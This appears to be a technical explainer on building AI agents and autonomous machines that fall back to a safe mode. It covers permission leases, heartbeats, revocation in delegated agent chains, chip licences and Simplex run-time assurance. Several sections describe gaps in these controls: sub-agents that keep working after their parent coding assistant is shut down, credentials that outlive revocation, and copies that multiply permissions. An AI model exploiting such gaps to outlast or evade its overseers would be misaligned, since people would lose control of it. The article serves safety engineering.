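# Designing AI systems that fall back to a safe mode when their assumptions expire

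## What it means for an assumption to expire, and what a safe mode is

People allow an AI system to act after testing it and judging the results good enough. That approval, like each decision the system makes, rests on assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for the approval or decision to be sound. Assumptions may concern the system's data, surroundings, model or permissions, and any of them can stop being true while the system runs. Engineers can prepare for this by building in a safe mode, so that when an assumption fails, the system stops, does less, or hands over to a person or a simpler program.

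Railways and nuclear plants have relied on such arrangements for generations, but builders of AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks through other software) are only starting to use them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 72 deal with authority. The surveyed works offer many ways to grant and check a permission but almost none to withdraw it during operation or let it expire.

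### A robot with four ways to go out of date

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along the pavements of a small city. Its street map is based on a survey from last month. Its obstacle model, a neural network that detects people, dogs and kerbs in the camera image, was trained on footage shot in summer. The city issues its operating permit one day at a time. A radio link connects it to a control room, where an operator can take over the steering.

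On Tuesday a water company digs up a pavement, and the robot's map becomes stale, meaning that it no longer matches the world. Nothing on the robot marks the change. The map also has an expiry, which is the end of a stated period of validity, set in advance by guessing how fast the world will change. The mapping firm chose Friday, so the robot drives for three days on a map that is stale but unexpired. On Saturday, in a quieter district, it rejects an expired map that is still accurate.

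Permissions have the same weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but has become stale or excessive. An agent's access token may still work after the task it was issued for has ended. A tool call that was appropriate as the first step of a job may be inappropriate as the fiftieth, after the agent has delegated the work several times.

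Then it snows. The obstacle model has not changed and its test results are as honest as before, but they describe summer streets. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates two questions here. A piece of evidence *e* supports an agent's authority at time *t* only if it is still valid at *t* and also applies to the present state of the system and its surroundings, *X*<sub>t</sub>:

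Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*<sub>t</sub>)

Shajari's example is a trading agent approved for certain levels of volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption removes the basis for that approval, even though the agent's model, strategy and credentials have not changed. The agent's authority should then shrink, perhaps to taking smaller positions or only making recommendations. Shajari has tested the scheme only in trading scenarios with a simulated broker, but the distinction between a change in the agent and a change in the conditions it was approved for is useful whether or not the software succeeds.

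The robot's permit is a lease, which lapses after a fixed period unless somebody renews it. The city can also revoke the permit before it expires, but this works only if the message reaches the robot and the robot obeys it. If the city renews a 24-hour permit at midnight, revokes it at one in the morning and the message gets lost, the robot may keep driving for another 23 hours. A shorter lease would reduce that time but require more frequent renewals.

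Some recent designs for software agents set the length of a lease according to what the permission allows. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the longest lease for a permission *x* is *L*/*w*(*x*), where *L* is a constant and *w*(*x*) is the permission's weight. With *L* at 60 minutes, an agent may hold a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20, because writing has three times the weight. The issuer ends the lease without needing the agent's cooperation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a rule for delegation: an agent that passes a permission on may shorten its remaining life but not extend it. An agent that needs authority for a long time must then renew it often, and each renewal leaves a record. An intruder who captures an agent gets only the permissions that have not yet expired.

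A daily renewal is too slow for the radio link, so the control room sends the robot a short signal, called a heartbeat, every second. A missing heartbeat is enough reason for the robot to act.

### Three triggers

The fallback is the simpler or more limited behaviour that takes over from normal operation. Engineers call the switch to it a trip. Any of three events can cause a trip.

An assumption can expire at a set time, as the map does on Friday. Web certificates work the same way, and browsers check their end dates. A time limit is easy to implement and requires no understanding of the assumption it guards, but for the same reason it can't detect the hole in the pavement on Tuesday.

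A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds. The robot might compare its neural network's reports with echoes from a plain ultrasonic sensor, and signal a violation when the sensor keeps finding objects that the network has missed. Such a monitor can detect the snow within minutes. A recital of the European law in *AI Act Documents* also suggests "fail-safe plans" that interrupt a high-risk system when anomalies appear or when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. But a monitor covers only what its designers thought of, and it can break. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the safety of robots and other machines under AI control, lists incomplete coverage, stale inputs, wrong thresholds and alert overload among the ways monitors fail, and calls for designers to specify what happens when they do.

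A system can also fall back when an expected message fails to arrive. Leases and heartbeats both work this way, as do railway track circuits, in which a lost current counts as an occupied track. (A lease also needs a clock, but only to determine when to stop waiting for the renewal.) A cut cable, a crashed server and a jammed radio all trigger the fallback, and nobody has to diagnose the fault first. The drawback is needless fallbacks, since a robot that loses its heartbeat under a bridge reacts as it would if the control room had burned down. And if a program in the control room generates the heartbeat, the signal proves only that the program is running, not that the operator is awake.

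The waiting time matters because the robot keeps moving during it. If the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and switches to its safe mode after three seconds of silence, it covers 4.5 metres before it begins to brake.

### When no answer comes

At 11:45 p.m. the robot requests its new permit, but the city's server does not respond. A robot that fails closed stops when it cannot complete a required check, while one that fails open keeps operating, in this case with its old permit.

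The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic case for failing closed in 1975, under the name fail-safe defaults. They argued that a system should deny access unless it finds explicit permission. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse somebody who should have access, which people soon notice, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

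Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted every access checked, and they distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Shajari's trading example shows why. The system approves an order and queues it, but before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. A worker program that treats queued orders as approved will execute it anyway. Shajari's remedy is to number each version of the agent's authority and compare the numbers just before execution, so that an order approved under version 41 fails once version 42 is in force.

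Many machines follow the opposite rule and run until somebody tells them to stop. For example, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A stop button lets a person react to a danger that nobody built a monitor for. But if the operator is looking elsewhere or the link is down, the system receives no stop command and keeps running. A designer can provide both a stop button and a heartbeat.

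Treating a missing answer as a no may not always be safe. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* argues that Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of systems whose purpose is to use information. A user whom such a system refuses keeps whatever access she had before, which can hardly be dangerous. But a missing answer can be dangerous when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack flooded a heating system's internet connection. The heaters rebooted each time they failed to reach their server, and the repeated rebooting eventually shut the heating down. The residents had a freezing week before somebody disconnected the system by hand.

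Massacci's objection seems right, so the principle needs a condition. Refusal is a good default when it leads to a safe state, in which the system can remain without causing the harm that the designers want to prevent. A delivery robot stopped on a pavement is usually in a safe state, but one stopped in the middle of a road is not.

### What a design must specify for each assumption

A design needs more detail than "the robot stops if something goes wrong." *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks for five things for every monitored condition: the assumption itself, the signal and how often it updates, the rule for deciding when the assumption is no longer valid, the required response and its deadline, and the person or body responsible for confirming the event. The design should also specify how the system returns to normal operation. A complete set for the delivery robot might look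 like this, with invented numbers.

| Assumption | Signal and update rate | Rule for loss of validity | Response and deadline | Who confirms | How normal operation resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map matches the streets | Laser scan against map, twice a second; date of the map | Kerbs out of place for five seconds, or map past its expiry | Walking pace at once; parked within two minutes | Mapping team | New survey of the block |
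| The obstacle model suits the conditions | Network against ultrasonic sensor, ten times a second | Three missed objects in a minute | Half speed and no road crossings, within one second | Operator on duty | Ten minutes without a miss, then operator's approval |
| The city permits operation | Signed renewal, once a day | No renewal by 23:45 | Parked by midnight | City permit office | New permit |
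| The control room can reach the robot | Heartbeat, once a second | Three seconds of silence | Immediate braking on a pavement; on a road, finish the crossing first | Operator, after testing the link | One minute of steady heartbeats, then operator's command |

The permit triggers the fallback at 23:45 because the robot needs up to fifteen minutes to reach a parking bay. If the robot waited until the permit expired, it would have to travel there without permission to move. Any lease on a physical machine must likewise leave enough time for the fallback to finish before the lease expires.

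The last column deserves more attention than it gets. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would let a system resume only after the problem is gone and somebody has renewed its authority, and would limit automatic recovery attempts. The heaters in Lappeenranta had no such limit. But people who must approve every restart grow tired of it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that excessive approval requests lead users to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, which bring back the stale authority the requests were meant to prevent.

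A table like this can hide a shared fault because its rows look independent. If the robot finds its parking bay with the same map that has just failed, the fallback depends on the assumption whose failure triggered it. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey of machines that act in the physical world, notes more generally that one failure of sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to proceed and the fallback. Testing each safeguard separately will not reveal such a shared fault.

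### Stopping, doing less and carrying on

The simplest fallback is to stop. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) call a system "fail-safe" if it gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it poses no unreasonable risk. They also caution about the "minimal risk condition", the term in driving standards for the state an automated car reaches when it cannot finish its trip. One standard treats that state as safe by definition, but a car that has done everything its software prescribes may still have stopped somewhere dangerous.

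Stopping safely also takes preparation. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes supervisors that verify throughout the journey that at least one path to a safe state remains open. Their guarantee depends on the assumption that other road users will behave as the model predicts, which can also fail.

Graceful degradation means giving up functions in steps instead of stopping altogether. The half-speed robot in the snow is an example, and so is the "limp home" mode of a car engine. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes three steps for automated decision systems. When a monitored quantity crosses a hard threshold, the system restricts the actions it can take. If the breaches persist, it reverts to a conservative policy, and if the high risk continues, a person must authorize each commitment. Setting the thresholds requires a trade-off between missed detections,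 false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload.

A fail-operational system keeps a necessary function going after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. Engineers disagree about how much of the function must continue. Stolte and colleagues reserve the term for systems that maintain full performance, while the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom they quote, requires only a minimal level of service. Kopetz's definition fits AI systems better, since a backup as capable as the main model would probably be a similar model with similar weaknesses.

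A robot parked at the kerb can stay there without hurting anyone, so its safe mode only needs to cut power to its wheels. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, so its controls must keep working after a failure.

Aviation uses "fail-safe" differently for this reason. In its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells designers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic.

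### Kinds of evidence

Proofs establish what a design guarantees if real clocks, networks and machines behave as assumed. Accident and operating records show how safe modes perform over years of use, though a clean record may reflect light use or luck. Internet measurements show how very large numbers of machines and their owners handle expiry when no researcher is supervising them. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but only under conditions the experimenters chose. Studies of deployed AI are the best guide to how quickly real assumptions go stale. Attacks test a safe mode against someone who wants it to fail, and one successful attack is stronger evidence than many failed ones.

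## Proofs about authority that lapses unless it is renewed

The best-understood proofs about safe modes concern the lease, which computer scientists invented to deal with stale copies of files. A workstation without a disk fetches files from a shared server and keeps copies of those it uses often, but a copy goes stale when somebody changes the original. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed in *Leases* that the server attach a time limit to each copy.

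In their example, a user runs the typesetting program latex. The server sends the workstation a copy with a ten-second lease and won't change the program during that time without the workstation's approval. If the user runs latex again after five seconds, the workstation can use its copy without asking. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server first. When somebody installs a new version, the server asks each leaseholder for approval, and a leaseholder that approves discards its copy.

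Suppose the network cable breaks. The workstation cannot check for a new version, but it may use its copy until the lease ends and must then stop. Once the lease has ended, the old copy is out of use, so the server may install the new version even though it cannot check whether the workstation is still running. Both machines have the length of the lease from the start, so neither has to send a message to end it. Even a server that crashes and loses its record of leases can recover safely by waiting as long as the longest lease it ever granted before it changes anything.

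The Andrew file system, from the same period, by contrast had leases that in effect never ended. The server notified workstations when a file changed, but if a notice could not get through, the server made the change anyway. The workstation then used stale data until it next contacted the server, which could take up to ten minutes.

### Two clocks that disagree

A lease requires a known limit on how fast the server's and holder's clocks drift apart, but the clocks can show different times because the server can state the lease as a duration. It is dangerous if the server's clock runs fast, because the server then changes the file too early, or if the holder's clock runs slow, because the holder then keeps relying on the lease too long. The opposite errors only cause extra requests.

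Take a 60-second lease, and suppose that each clock may run up to 1% fast or slow. The holder starts timing when it sends its request. The server cannot have granted the lease before that moment, so the holder's count always starts first, however slow the network is. In the worst case, a fast server clock counts 60 seconds in 60/1.01 = 59.4 real seconds. During that time a slow holder's clock advances by only 59.4 × 0.99 = 58.8 seconds. The holder must therefore stop when its own clock shows

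60 × 0.99/1.01 ≈ 58.8 seconds.

The margin is 1.2 seconds per lease. For the delivery robot's 24-hour permit, the same 1% clock error would require a margin of about 28 minutes, though ordinary quartz clocks are much more accurate than that.

The guarantee depends on the error bound being correct. If the holder's clock runs 5% slow, it takes 61.9 real seconds to reach 58.8, but the server may have passed control to someone else after 59.4. For the 2.5 seconds in between, both the old holder and the new one could act as if they had control. Gray and Cheriton considered clock failures much rarer than crashes or lost messages, and expected timestamps in the messages to expose them quickly. That seems reasonable for accidental failures, but less so when an attacker falsifies a clock.

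A program can also overrun its lease even with perfect clocks, if it checks the time, freezes for three seconds and then acts. It is safer to put the check in whatever carries out the action, such as a robot's motor controller.

### How long a lease should last

Gray and Cheriton's model shows how much extra renewal traffic a shorter lease causes. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, one request covers 1 + *Rt* reads on average. They measured 0.864 reads a second while a programmer's workstation recompiled software. At that rate, a ten-second lease covers 9.6 reads, which reduces the checking traffic to about a tenth of what it would be without leases. A 60-second lease would reduce it to about 2%. Extending the lease from ten seconds to 60 therefore saves little more traffic, but the server may have to wait six times as long for a leaseholder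 it cannot reach.

The researchers thought ten seconds was about right for a lease, although their measurements came from a single workstation. For a slower network, where each round trip takes a tenth of a second, they calculated that ten-second leases would make responses 10% slower than leases that never end, and 30-second leases would make them 3.6% slower.

Short leases also cause needless fallbacks when a system briefly loses contact. Leaving the clock margin aside, a robot that renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds can keep operating normally through any radio gap shorter than 40 seconds. With a 15-second lease renewed every 5 seconds, that limit drops to 10 seconds.

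Seconds may be the wrong unit for limiting a software agent's authority, because a faster agent can make more unauthorized requests in the same time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the number of such requests by multiplying the agent's speed by the lifetime of its credential, the signed data that proves its permission to a service. During a 60-second lease, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 unauthorized requests, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000.

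Parakhin's alternative is a credential that expires after a fixed number of operations. If the agent must renew after every 50 calls, it can make at most 50 calls after a revocation, however fast it works. In Parakhin's simulation, the leases allowed 6,000 unauthorized calls, revocation messages with a short network delay allowed 500, and the 50-call credentials allowed 50. These results follow from the arithmetic, so the simulation mainly confirms that the program is correct. The bound applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten permissions could make 500 calls. A count alone also sets no time limit, so a slow agent could keep its last few calls for months. A designer would probably want both a count and a time limit, though neither helps much if a single call can do serious harm, such as emptying a bank account.

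### When agents delegate to other agents

A person may authorize a planning agent, which delegates part of the job to a second agent, which delegates part of that to a third. Several designs published in 2026 prohibit delegation from extending how long a permission lasts, but they state this rule in different ways.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* writes it as

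τ<sub>*i*+1</sub> ≤ τ<sub>*i*</sub>,

where τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the lifetime of the permission at step *i* of the chain. This is weaker than it looks, because it compares durations. Suppose the planner receives a 60-minute permission at 12:00 and delegates it at 12:50 for another 60 minutes. The inequality holds, yet the second agent's permission would run until 13:50, long after the planner's own had ended. A second rule closes the gap. Each time an agent acts, the system removes expired permissions from every step of the chain and allows only what is left in all of them. After 13:00 the planner's step is empty, so the second agent can do nothing. The paper argues for these properties from the structure of the design and does not offer a formal proof.

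Yakung (2026), in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, applies the rule to clock times instead:

child's expiry = min(requested expiry, parent's expiry).

The second agent's credential now ends at 13:00, and a service can check this without examining the rest of the chain. The proof is that no credential expires later than the one above it, so none expires later than the first. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identities, enforces a similar limit cryptographically, so a delegation that extends the expiry fails verification. It favors credentials that last under an hour over a system for revoking them.

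An intruder who captures the second agent at 12:40 therefore gets at most the permissions that every agent above it also holds, and loses them at 13:00 unless they are renewed. If the planner has not noticed the intrusion and renews at 12:55, the intruder gets the new credential too. The time limit ends the intruder's access only after the renewals stop.

Yakung's draft goes too far when it states that the cap on expiry lets the revocation of a parent effectively expire its descendants without any lookup. If the planner's credential is revoked at 12:10, the second agent's still carries an expiry of 13:00, and a service that does not consult the revocation list will accept it until then. Since the draft allows credentials of up to 24 hours, the gap could last most of a day. (The draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and was itself due to expire on 27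 September 2026.)

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that sends out 50 sub-agents with one-hour credentials and then starts to produce insecure code. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the sub-agents can go on changing the company's software for up to an hour. The paper describes a way to eliminate most of that delay.

Under Deochake's protocol the parent agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, which contains the number of the current ten-second interval. A sub-agent must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it identifies itself to a service. The service checks the signature with a public key it already has, compares the interval with its own clock, and does not need to contact anyone. Once the parent stops, the sub-agents can continue for at most

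*W* + Δ + ε,

where *W* is the greatest age at which services accept a heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the clock error. With the recommended settings this comes to 40 seconds, against 3,600 for a one-hour credential.

The protocol does not detect trouble, so somebody must notice it and stop the parent. It also fails if an intruder steals the parent's signing key. The intruder can then produce heartbeats indefinitely, so the services need a revocation message after all. Deochake proposes keeping the key in protected hardware. A network fault between the parent and its sub-agents also ends the sub-agents' authority, even if the parent is healthy.

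### What expiry leaves running

These bounds all concern when a credential stops working, but a job that an agent has already started may no longer need the credential. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a user may withdraw approval after an assistant has queued a message but before it goes out. A delegated agent can likewise keep working after its parent has changed the plan.

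Copying an agent can also multiply its permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent with permission to spend 100 units that produces two modified versions of itself. If each version inherits the permission, the pair can spend 200. In the same way, two copies of an agent under Parakhin's 50-call limit could make 100 calls unless they shared one counter. Restoring an old version from a backup can also bring back a permission it had lost. Zhu and Wang propose giving every version a new identity, even when its code is identical to an earlier one, and dividing the existing allowance among the copies. A central ledger would track the allowances, and a gateway would check it before each protected action.

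*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines a goal for unfinished jobs called root-scoped quiescence. A system reaches it when no further action can take effect under the original grant of authority, called the "root". Work that rests on other grants may continue.

For example, a purchasing agent queues a supplier payment with a payment service at 16:00, to go out at 18:00. The agent's credential expires at 17:00 and its program exits. At 17:05 the company decides that nothing more should happen under the purchasing grant, but the payment service is still set to take the job from the queue at 18:00 and pay with its own credentials, without checking the agent's. The protocol then runs as follows.

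1. A central ledger retires the grant, so nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The ledger also fixes a list of the services that the grant's work could have reached, and of the jobs that have passed between them. The payment could still go out.
2. The system finds the work that rests on the retired grant, which includes the payment. If the finance department had independently authorized the same payment, the system could move it to that grant in one recorded step and let it proceed.
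3. Each service on the list installs a fence at the point where an action becomes final. The payment service's fence goes up at 17:06 and rejects every later attempt under the old grant. Had the service accepted the payment at 17:05 and a half, the payment would stand and the service would issue a receipt for it.
4. The services account for jobs in transit. Every transfer has a unique number, and the sender's record must match the receiver's. Otherwise two queues could each report correctly that they were empty while a job was travelling between them.
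5. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines them. It declares the grant quiescent only if every report is complete. If it finds a live job, the verdict is "not quiescent", and if information is missing, "indeterminate". No amount of waiting turns a missing report into a success.

At 18:00 the payment service tries to pay, and the fence stops it.

Zhu and Wang prove that once the verifier has issued its certificate, no listed service will accept another action under the retired grant. The proof assumes that the list is complete, the records are exact and every service enforces its fence. If a service has no fence, no reliable expiry and no way to query its jobs, certainty is impossible, because the service would look the same from outside whether or not it had a pending job. This may be common, since MCP and A2A, two widely used protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each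 other, treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to honour.

They tested the design with a small program on one machine, without a real payment or cloud service. When the program only cancelled a scheduled action, the action still took effect in both trials. It also took effect in the one trial where the program retired the grant without a fence. With the fence, the program rejected the action both times. The test shows why the fence is necessary, but it gives no evidence about how real providers would behave.

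The fence is also a message that has to arrive, and leases were meant to remove the dependence on such messages. A simpler partial remedy would apply Yakung's rule to jobs as well as credentials. The queued payment would carry the expiry time of the credential that created it, and the payment service would check that time before paying. The payment booked for 18:00 would then fail without any message from the company, but every legitimate job meant to run after the agent has finished would fail too. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that a job is closed only if the service has a trusted source of time and a stated bound on its clock error.

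### Licences for AI chips

Some researchers propose applying leases to the hardware that trains and runs AI models. In this scheme, usually called offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has a current licence from a regulator or the manufacturer. The licence is a small signed file issued for one chip. The chip verifies the signature, rejects licences it has used before, and stops or slows down when the licence runs out. It needs no internet connection, because someone can carry the file into the data centre. The licence can cover an amount of computation instead of a period of time, in which case the chip needs a protected counter but no trusted clock.

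The main attraction is enforcement of export controls. Once smugglers have taken a chip abroad, a government may never find it, and a revocation message would probably not reach it. A chip that needs a renewed licence would still stop working when the licence expired. In a design published in 2024, James Petrie argued that manufacturers could add such licences by updating a chip's firmware (its built-in software), if the chip already verified its firmware, prevented a return to older versions and had secure memory. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 met these conditions. Petrie accepted that a skilled attacker could defeat the scheme by tampering with the hardware, but thought this would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

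Nvidia objects to such controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit kill switches built into chips. Unlike a remote switch, a licence gives nobody a way to stop a chip before the current term ends. But whoever controls the signing key can refuse to renew the licence, and if the issuer loses the key or goes out of service, every chip that depends on it will stop when its licence expires. Longer terms would allow more time for repairs but would also let a smuggled chip run longer. Stopping is usually safe for a chip that is training a model, but may not be for one that a hospital relies on.

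Another objection is that buyers who fear a cut-off may choose another supplier. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

At the start of 2026, expiring licences for AI chips were still a proposal, and no major manufacturer had announced a chip that required one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. As introduced, the bill would not require chips to stop working when a licence expired.

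## Proofs about switching to a backup, and about how soon change can be noticed

Like the delivery robot, which has to start parking before its permit expires, a faster machine must start its fallback while the fallback can still work, but it may have only seconds to do so. The best-known proofs about when to switch concern the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

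Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A complex program that nobody has proved correct sorts a list, and a short program checks whether the items are in order. If they are not, a simple program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. A steering error can't always be corrected afterward in this way, because the car may already have hit something by the time anyone can see that the command was wrong. In a Simplex system, a complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the machine. A decision module checks at regular intervals whether a simple, verified backup controller could still take over, and switches to the backup before it is too late.

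### When the backup can still take over

The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety requirement at present. For a car driving towards a wall, these are all the states in which it has not hit the wall. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that includes a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. The recoverable region is smaller. It contains only the states from which the backup can keep the machine in the safe set indefinitely. If the backup brakes at a rate *a*, a car at speed *v* and distance *d* from the wall is recoverable when

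*d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*.

At 15 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 22.5 metres.

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues state that the decision module must switch to the backup if the machine could reach a state outside the recoverable region before the next check.

The proof goes check by check. The machine starts in a recoverable state. If the rule lets the complex controller continue, the machine will still be recoverable at the next check. If the rule requires a trip, the backup takes over at once, from a state that the previous check showed to be recoverable. The machine therefore never leaves the recoverable region. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace a neural network without repeating it.

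### How old data shrinks the margin

Suppose the car is heading for a fixed obstacle and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. The car covers 1.5 metres between checks, so it must trip while it is still 24 metres away. If the distance reading is also half a second old, the car is 7.5 metres closer than the reading shows. It must then trip when the reading falls to

22.5 + 15 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 31.5 metres.

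*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general technique of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on the length of a time step and the fastest rate at which the state can change. Adding the age of the data to the time step extends the technique to stale readings.

The same calculation applies when a sensor stops working. If the last reading was 50 metres, each second without a new one reduces the distance the car can assume is clear by 15 metres, and it must brake after about 1.7 seconds. With a heartbeat, the designer has to choose the waiting time in advance, but here it follows from the speed and the distance. The car can tolerate a long gap in its data when it is far from any obstacle, and that gap shrinks almost to zero as it gets close to one.

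The margin grows again if the obstacle can move. A pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.9 metres during the 0.6 seconds of delay and another 4.5 metres while the car brakes, so the car must trip at 36.9 metres.

### What the proof assumes

The calculation depends on an accurate figure for the brakes. On a snowy road where the car can slow by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 56 metres to stop. A decision module that still uses the dry-road figure will switch to the backup far too late, although its program is correct and its proof is valid, because its recoverable region is out of date.

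Yang and colleagues also assume that the module takes its samples on time, that the complex controller's command stays constant between samples, and that the hardware works. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Sha himself later studied physical damage. *RSimplex*, his paper with Wang and Hovakimyan, explains that damage can change how a machine responds to commands, so a backup designed for the intact machine may fail.

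Few researchers write down what they assume about the quality of their data. For *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on guarantees for computer-controlled machines, and labelled them by subject. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model, but only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, and under 6% timing. The survey left out research on real-time scheduling, which may explain the low figure for timing. The researchers suspect that the figure for sensing is low because many papers take accurate sensors for granted.

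*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally how much a gap between model and machine can matter. The researchers built a Simplex system for a wheeled robot meant for city deliveries. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path, as it would on a pavement, and the decision module checked every 0.05 seconds. The researchers deliberately made the complex controller fail. In simulation, they did this by reversing its steering for three seconds.

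The first tests were in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. Looking one step ahead was enough there, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same setting failed in every configuration, with largest deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres. Looking ten steps ahead worked when the robot had a single backup, but sometimes failed when it could switch between two. The robot stayed within the limit throughout only when it looked 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres.

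The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. A longer look-ahead compensated for them but caused earlier trips. The researchers found its length by trial, so the real robot's safety margin depends on tests as well as the proof. They would like to include slip and motor delay in the proof in future work. In a final trial on an urban track, they used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with a look-ahead of 12 steps. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run, but there were only three runs.

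### Backups that nobody has verified

The backup needs a proof that holds for unlimited time, which is often hard to get. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) note in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers, including the original ones on Simplex, assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule without showing how to obtain them. When researchers calculate a recoverable region, it is usually too small because their methods overestimate where the machine might go, and the errors build up over time. This is safe, but it makes the system switch to the backup when it doesn't need to.

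Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region during operation. When the complex controller is about to leave it, the backup takes over while the software tries to prove that the backup could also have handled the states outside it. If the proof succeeds, the software adds those states to the region and no longer interferes there. On their simulated racing car, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute. A proof for additional states took less than a second, and an ordinary check about ten milliseconds. The number of proofs per lap fell as the region came to match the route the car drove.

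Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) do without the verified backup in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their decision module always holds a complete plan for reaching safety, and replaces it only with another that it has checked. Each step works as follows.

1. The complex controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup, which may also be a neural network, proposes a sequence of commands that begins with this one and ends somewhere the machine can remain safely, such as parked at the roadside.
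3. The decision module calculates where the sequence would lead. If the machine would stay safe throughout and forever afterwards, the module stores the sequence in place of the old one and carries out its first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the calculation does not finish in time, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it already has.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans. A late answer counts as a refusal, and the machine still has a safe plan to follow.

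In tests of the design, simulated F-16s flew towards each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks based on a collision avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew with the networks alone, two of them came within 175 feet of each other. With the stored plans, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, though the closest pair came within 1,500.5 feet of each other.

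Such a narrow margin is acceptable only if the decision module predicts the aircraft's movements almost perfectly. It could do so here because it used the same model as the simulation. Given what happened to Jäger's robot, a designer would want a wider margin in a real aircraft. A stored plan can also become unsafe. For example, stopping at the roadside is no longer safe if another car has parked there, unless the module allowed for that when it accepted the plan.

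### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force has flown a system of this kind since 2014. In the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, the complex controller is the human pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the path is about to come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre itself.

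Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

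Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014 and is installed on more than 600 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. The counts probably differ because the sources date from different times.

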